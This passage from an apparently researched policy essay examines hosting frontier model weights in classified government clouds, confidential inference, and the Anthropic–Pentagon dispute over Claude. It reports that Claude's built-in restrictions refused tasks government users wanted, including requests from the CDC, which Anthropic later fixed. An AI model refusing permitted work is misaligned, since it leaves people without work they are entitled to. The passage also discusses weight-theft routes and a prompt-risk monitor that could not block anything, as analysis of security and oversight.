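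The developer must also trust the program that handles the decrypted weights. A provider that builds this program could add a hidden way to copy the weights out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a build process that produces an identical program every time, so that each party can build it from the published code and compare the results. The developer must revoke old versions' access to the key, because an attacker could otherwise run a version with a known flaw and the key server would send it the key.

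Providers already make related promises about customers' data. AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7 is now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) says that neither Amazon's nor Anthropic's operators can see customers' prompts and responses. Protecting the weights is a separate task. Today's commercial designs also aren't meant to stop physical attacks, the kind Habryka had in mind. A region's guards and cameras would partly make up for this, so these designs and the region's physical security work well together.

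Confidential inference covers only running a finished model. Training it further would require similar protection, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave out of their design. They recommend that a developer destroy the unencrypted weights after preparing the encrypted version, since any readable copy left behind would be easier to steal.

For a public model, this approach could do more than a classified region because a developer can apply it at every site. If it cut the risk at each of the ten ordinary sites from 5% to 1%, the chance of losing the model in a year would fall from 41% to about 10% while the model stayed on sale. For a withdrawn model, the developer could also keep the key server switched off, connecting it only when someone had permission to run the model.

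## What control the government would gain over a model

A developer gets the most protection from a classified region by keeping the only copy of a model there. This also puts the developer in its weakest position in a dispute with the government, because it has no other copy. In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute over how the armed forces could use Claude. The court records describe in unusual detail what each side could do to a model already running on classified machines.

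### Four powers over a hosted model

Hosting a model's weights in a classified government cloud region would immediately give the government some kinds of control over the model, but the government would need a contract or a statute to gain the legal right to use it.

| Power | Does it come with hosting? | How else the government could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical custody | Partly: the provider owns the machines, but on a site the government has approved | Run the model on its own machines, as Los Alamos does |
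| Deciding who may enter | Yes, through clearances | Require vetting at private sites by contract or statute |
| Revoking accreditation | Yes | Only by making accreditation a condition of running a model elsewhere |
| Legal right to use or copy the weights | No | A licence, another contract or a statute |

In a commercial region, the provider's cleared staff run the machines, so officials would not hold the weights. But government rules would determine what could leave. Agencies normally treat a drive that has been connected to a Secret machine as Secret until someone has checked it, and nobody can read through terabytes of weights to confirm that they contain no hidden classified information. A developer that wanted to leave might therefore need the government's permission to take its own model.

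The government also decides who gets a clearance, and the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to one. Officials could keep a developer's best engineers out of the classified region without doing anything to the weights themselves. If DISA withdrew a cloud service's authorisation, every agency using the service would suffer, so an official in a dispute with one developer would more likely end the contract that justified the developer's clearance, or tell the provider to remove the developer's model.

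None of this gives the government the right to use the weights for its own purposes. The Pentagon normally buys commercial software under the same licence as other customers, though it can negotiate a different one. A company keeps ownership of its research even if it asks the government to classify it. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can be property, so the government may have to pay if it takes one. The Defense Production Act, a law from 1950, lets the president make companies put defence orders first, but it is far from clear that the act could force a developer to hand over weights or retrain a model.

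Government custody of the weights would still make unauthorised copying easier. An administrator who can read the weights can copy them even if the contract forbids it, and the developer might never find out.

### How the Pentagon removed Claude

Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (2026) reports that Claude was the first frontier model on classified US government networks. Most of what is known about the dispute that followed comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users had a special version, Claude Gov. Its terms allowed foreign intelligence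 analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human intervention.

The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

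Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that existing law was not written for the kinds of surveillance AI makes possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it disagreed.

The Pentagon held that a supplier should not limit the armed forces beyond what the law requires. Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the court record linked that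 operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use of Claude.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for heavy users such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.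 He formalised the designation on 3 March, and within days the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its organisations to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The Pentagon kept using Claude for half a year even though it had called Anthropic a national security risk. A source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on the military's secure networks, told Scientific American that swapping models was simple (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). But people had built working habits and software around Claude, and each replacement needed security approval. Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved by 10 September, a little after the 180 days had run out, and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

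The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had White House permission to keep using Mythos. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 23 June, in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, that parts of the agency had nevertheless lost access to the model. A developer that relied on one powerful official's promise of access to a region might find that promise equally unreliable.

### Why two courts disagreed

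Hegseth had used two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism. The 2010 law in her case concerns an adversary who might sabotage a system, and she held that it did not cover a company that openly insisted on a contract term. She also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the formal designation to say they were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

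The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, handled the challenge under a broader 2018 law. In April it refused to suspend the designation after weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's AI supply during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation 2–1. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so that it stops working as the buyer needs, and the majority held that good motives make no difference.

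Anthropic had argued that it could not switch Claude off remotely. The court's majority replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", Bot Mutiny reported. The judges also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once blocked tasks that government users wanted (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). In at least one of these cases, requests were refused because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

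Judge Karen Henderson dissented. In her view, "manipulate" in this law means deliberate and deceptive subversion, not honest enforcement of a restriction the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The designation under the 2018 law is still in force and bars Claude from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon. After the first rulings in April, MeriTalk reported that contractors could still use Claude elsewhere and that Anthropic could work with other agencies. Lin's August ruling left this largely unchanged. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and 17 former senior officials filed a brief in support. The court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.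 Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published that day, Morse (2026) judged a rehearing likely based on the court's record in similar cases.

The dispute concerned a product the Pentagon used, not a developer's private research. But if a developer kept its most valuable model in a Secret region and the Pentagon excluded it on similar terms, the developer would have about six months to find somewhere else to keep the weights. Nevo's programme for a purpose-built site would take two to three years. A developer could negotiate a longer notice period and a right to remove its weights, though officials who invoke a national security law may not feel bound by either.

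### What other companies agreed to

OpenAI announced a deal covering the military's classified networks within hours of Hegseth's announcement. According to Scientific American, it first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, then added limits on surveillance after a backlash from the public and its own staff. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safeguards that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater".

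The Pentagon went further in May 2026, when eight companies, including Google, agreed to put their AI on its classified networks, at IL6 and what it calls Impact Level 7. DISA's published scale stops at IL6, so Level 7 presumably means networks for material above Secret. Hegseth's January order applies to every AI contract, so these agreements presumably also allow any lawful use, although OpenAI's case suggests that a company can still negotiate additional limits.

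A contract that permits "any lawful use" lets the government decide, at least at first, what the law allows. For example, an agency can lawfully buy some commercial records of Americans' movements, and a capable model could combine millions of them into detailed profiles. People disagree about whether that would count as mass surveillance. If the contract forbids mass surveillance, the developer can enforce the ban in court, but only if it learns of a violation.

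The Pentagon has also made itself less dependent on any one developer. Michael said that relying on a single model was a mistake, regardless of one's opinion of Anthropic. He also said that users of Maven, a military intelligence system run by Palantir, preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. Michael was not a neutral judge, but having several working alternatives weakens a supplier's bargaining position. These agreements cover running finished models, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that they let the Pentagon copy the weights for other purposes.

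### Restricting a model the government does not host

A developer that stays out of classified regions is still subject to government control. In June 2026 the US government issued an export-control order on Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic served commercially, and Nextgov reported that the company suspended its top models in response. The government did not need to hold the weights or own the data centre. Anthropic has since offered later models, including Mythos 5.2, so the suspension did not end its frontier business.

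Export controls limit who may receive a technology. Under US rules, releasing a controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export. A developer with customers in many countries and foreign researchers on its staff may find it quicker to withdraw a model than to check everyone who uses it.

The government can already use an export order to stop a company from sharing a model, but the order doesn't give the government a copy. Hosting the model would mainly add the ability to keep it and to keep its owner away from it. Claude, for example, kept running on military networks after the government had broken with Anthropic, its maker, and Anthropic had no technical means of stopping it.

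Custody of one version of a model loses value over time because, without the developer's researchers, the Pentagon would be left with an ageing model while rivals improved theirs. The developer's remaining leverage comes from developing the next version, but it would lose much of that leverage if it did its research inside the region.

### Arguments for government custody

Supporters can point out that the government has intelligence about foreign spies. Officials could warn a developer about a particular employee or supplier without revealing the source to people who lack clearances. An agency with its own secrets in the same building would also want to investigate an intrusion quickly. But a developer with a clearance can get such warnings without moving its weights, and Anthropic already had a clearance.

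Custody might also deter some thieves through the threat of a harsher government response, though not those who expect to copy the file unnoticed.

The argument from public accountability is about who should decide, rather than how secure the site is. A very capable model could affect millions of people who have no say in a company's decisions, whereas voters can at least remove a president. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said after the April ruling that operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported. The appeals court's majority took a similar view of who should balance the risks. Amodei had accepted that private companies do not make military decisions, so the disagreement was about whether a supplier may refuse to take part in some of them.

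The government's handling of the case weakens this argument. The 2010 law requires the defence secretary to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical letters that did not discuss any. The Pentagon's own rules also call for a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, provided it instead. The district court rejected the government's claim that such lapses were harmless. Public officials may in principle be more accountable than executives, but Congress and the courts can only hold them to account if officials follow these procedures.

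### Arguments against it

Opponents worry most about pressure on developers. Anthropic told the court that the measures could cost it half or more of its defence-related revenue and "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it. One partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. The trade group CCIA warned of growing uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Vincent reported that the 17 former officials, including two former national security advisers, argued that the ruling would let any administration punish a company that fell out of favour.

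The government replies that it may choose its suppliers and that Anthropic had refused a term the government considered essential. None of this pressure depended on custody of the model, but Anthropic was able to refuse because its research and most of its business were elsewhere. A company whose researchers worked every day in a cloud region that the Pentagon controlled would find it much harder to refuse.

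Custody could also concentrate power in the executive branch. If the only copy of the most capable model were held at a government-controlled site, officials might be able to use it for surveillance or repression without a company's cooperation. Amodei warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism" in an essay published shortly before the dispute became public, and argued for firm limits on AI abuses within democracies. Hegseth made the opposite complaint, that "unelected tech executives" should not determine the fate of the armed forces. Both dangers are real, because a company with sole control of such a model would also hold a great deal of power.

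One compromise would be to divide control. The government would guard the building and the developer would control the keys that decrypt the weights, using the confidential inference design described earlier, so that neither could run the model alone. For a military system, the Pentagon would probably see the developer's key as the kind of veto it objected to. Anthropic's defence in court rested partly on having no such veto. Divided control therefore makes more sense for a developer's internal-only model than for one that soldiers depend on. The developer would have to write the division of control into its contract and check that the provider had built the system as promised.

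How much foreign business and how many foreign staff a developer would lose also depends on the kind of model. Customers abroad might distrust a company whose models were kept at US government sites, and foreign researchers generally could not enter those sites. An internal-only model has no customers to lose, and foreign users of American AI already depend on US law, as the export-control order showed. Losing staff is harder to avoid, because a developer that moved its most important research inside would have to exclude many of its foreign researchers from that work, and some would presumably leave for a laboratory that let them take part.

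### What secrecy does to oversight

Anthropic could not see how the armed forces used Claude. The district court found it undisputed that, once Claude was running on the Pentagon's systems, the company could not "access, alter, or shut down" the model. It also could not read users' prompts. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the monitor could not block anything. The company therefore had no technical means of enforcing its two prohibitions, and it would have had to learn of a breach from a user, a contractor or a journalist.

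The commercial version has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Agencies have an understandable reason to avoid such monitoring, since their questions may reveal secret operations. But a developer can't honestly promise the public that it will prevent certain uses on a network it can't observe. At most it can train the model to refuse them, and the appeals court treated such built-in restrictions as part of the risk.

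A developer running its own internal-only model in a classified region would see far more, because it would also be the user, but only cleared staff could inspect the records. Directors without clearances and foreign members of the company's safety team might have to rely on a colleague's summary. An employee who saw the model misused on secret work could report it to an inspector general or Congress, but could not lawfully give classified details to the press.

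Outside evaluators would face the same barrier. The Pentagon and its cloud providers already test each new version of Claude before they approve it, and Anthropic neither performs nor supervises those tests. An independent group would need cleared staff, a sponsor and an approved room. People with access to Sensitive Compartmented Information also agree to submit related writing for government review before they publish it. Outside evaluators could still give useful warnings in private, but the public would have less reason to trust a developer's claim that outsiders had checked its model.

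The government could hold the weights without understanding them. In July its lawyers told Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). If so, keeping independent specialists out of a region would also leave the government worse informed. Having them test a model before it moves in would partly solve this, but not if the model changes once inside or the developer has to move it in a hurry.

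Congressional committees and inspectors general can examine classified work, and the audit of the NSA after Snowden's leak shows that they sometimes find serious failures, though usually long after the event. In the Anthropic case, the company saw the four-page memo that justified its designation only after it had sued. If the dispute had been about a classified model, much of the evidence that the two courts discussed might have stayed secret.

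### Providers with models of their own

Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the main classified clouds, and all three build AI models. Amazon and Google have also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, as Microsoft has in OpenAI. A developer that moved into one of their classified regions would therefore depend on a competitor, or on a company with a stake in one.

A provider's staff might steal the weights, and when accelerators are scarce, the provider can influence which developer gets them first, what they cost and how quickly a new model enters the region. It would also learn how much computing its rival's research needed. Outsiders could not easily tell whether a delay was due to security rules or to favouritism. Amazon's investment in Anthropic gives it good reason to protect Anthropic's weights, but OpenAI might want firmer guarantees before it put its most valuable model in the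 same region.

The government can also put pressure on providers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are all military contractors, and all three supply Anthropic with computing. Taken literally, Hegseth's ban on commercial activity would have forced them to choose between Anthropic and the armed forces. That could have cut Anthropic off from much of its ordinary computing as well as from classified networks. Lin held that Hegseth had no legal authority to impose such a ban. A provider might still hesitate to defend a developer against the provider's own government customers.

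A developer could reduce its dependence on a single provider by preparing its software to run on more than one, and by agreeing on prices and a share of the accelerators in advance. CoreWeave and Leidos, neither of which sells a frontier model, would offer another choice if their planned service opens. A developer that wanted only one copy of the weights could prepare a second site and leave it empty until the weights had to move.
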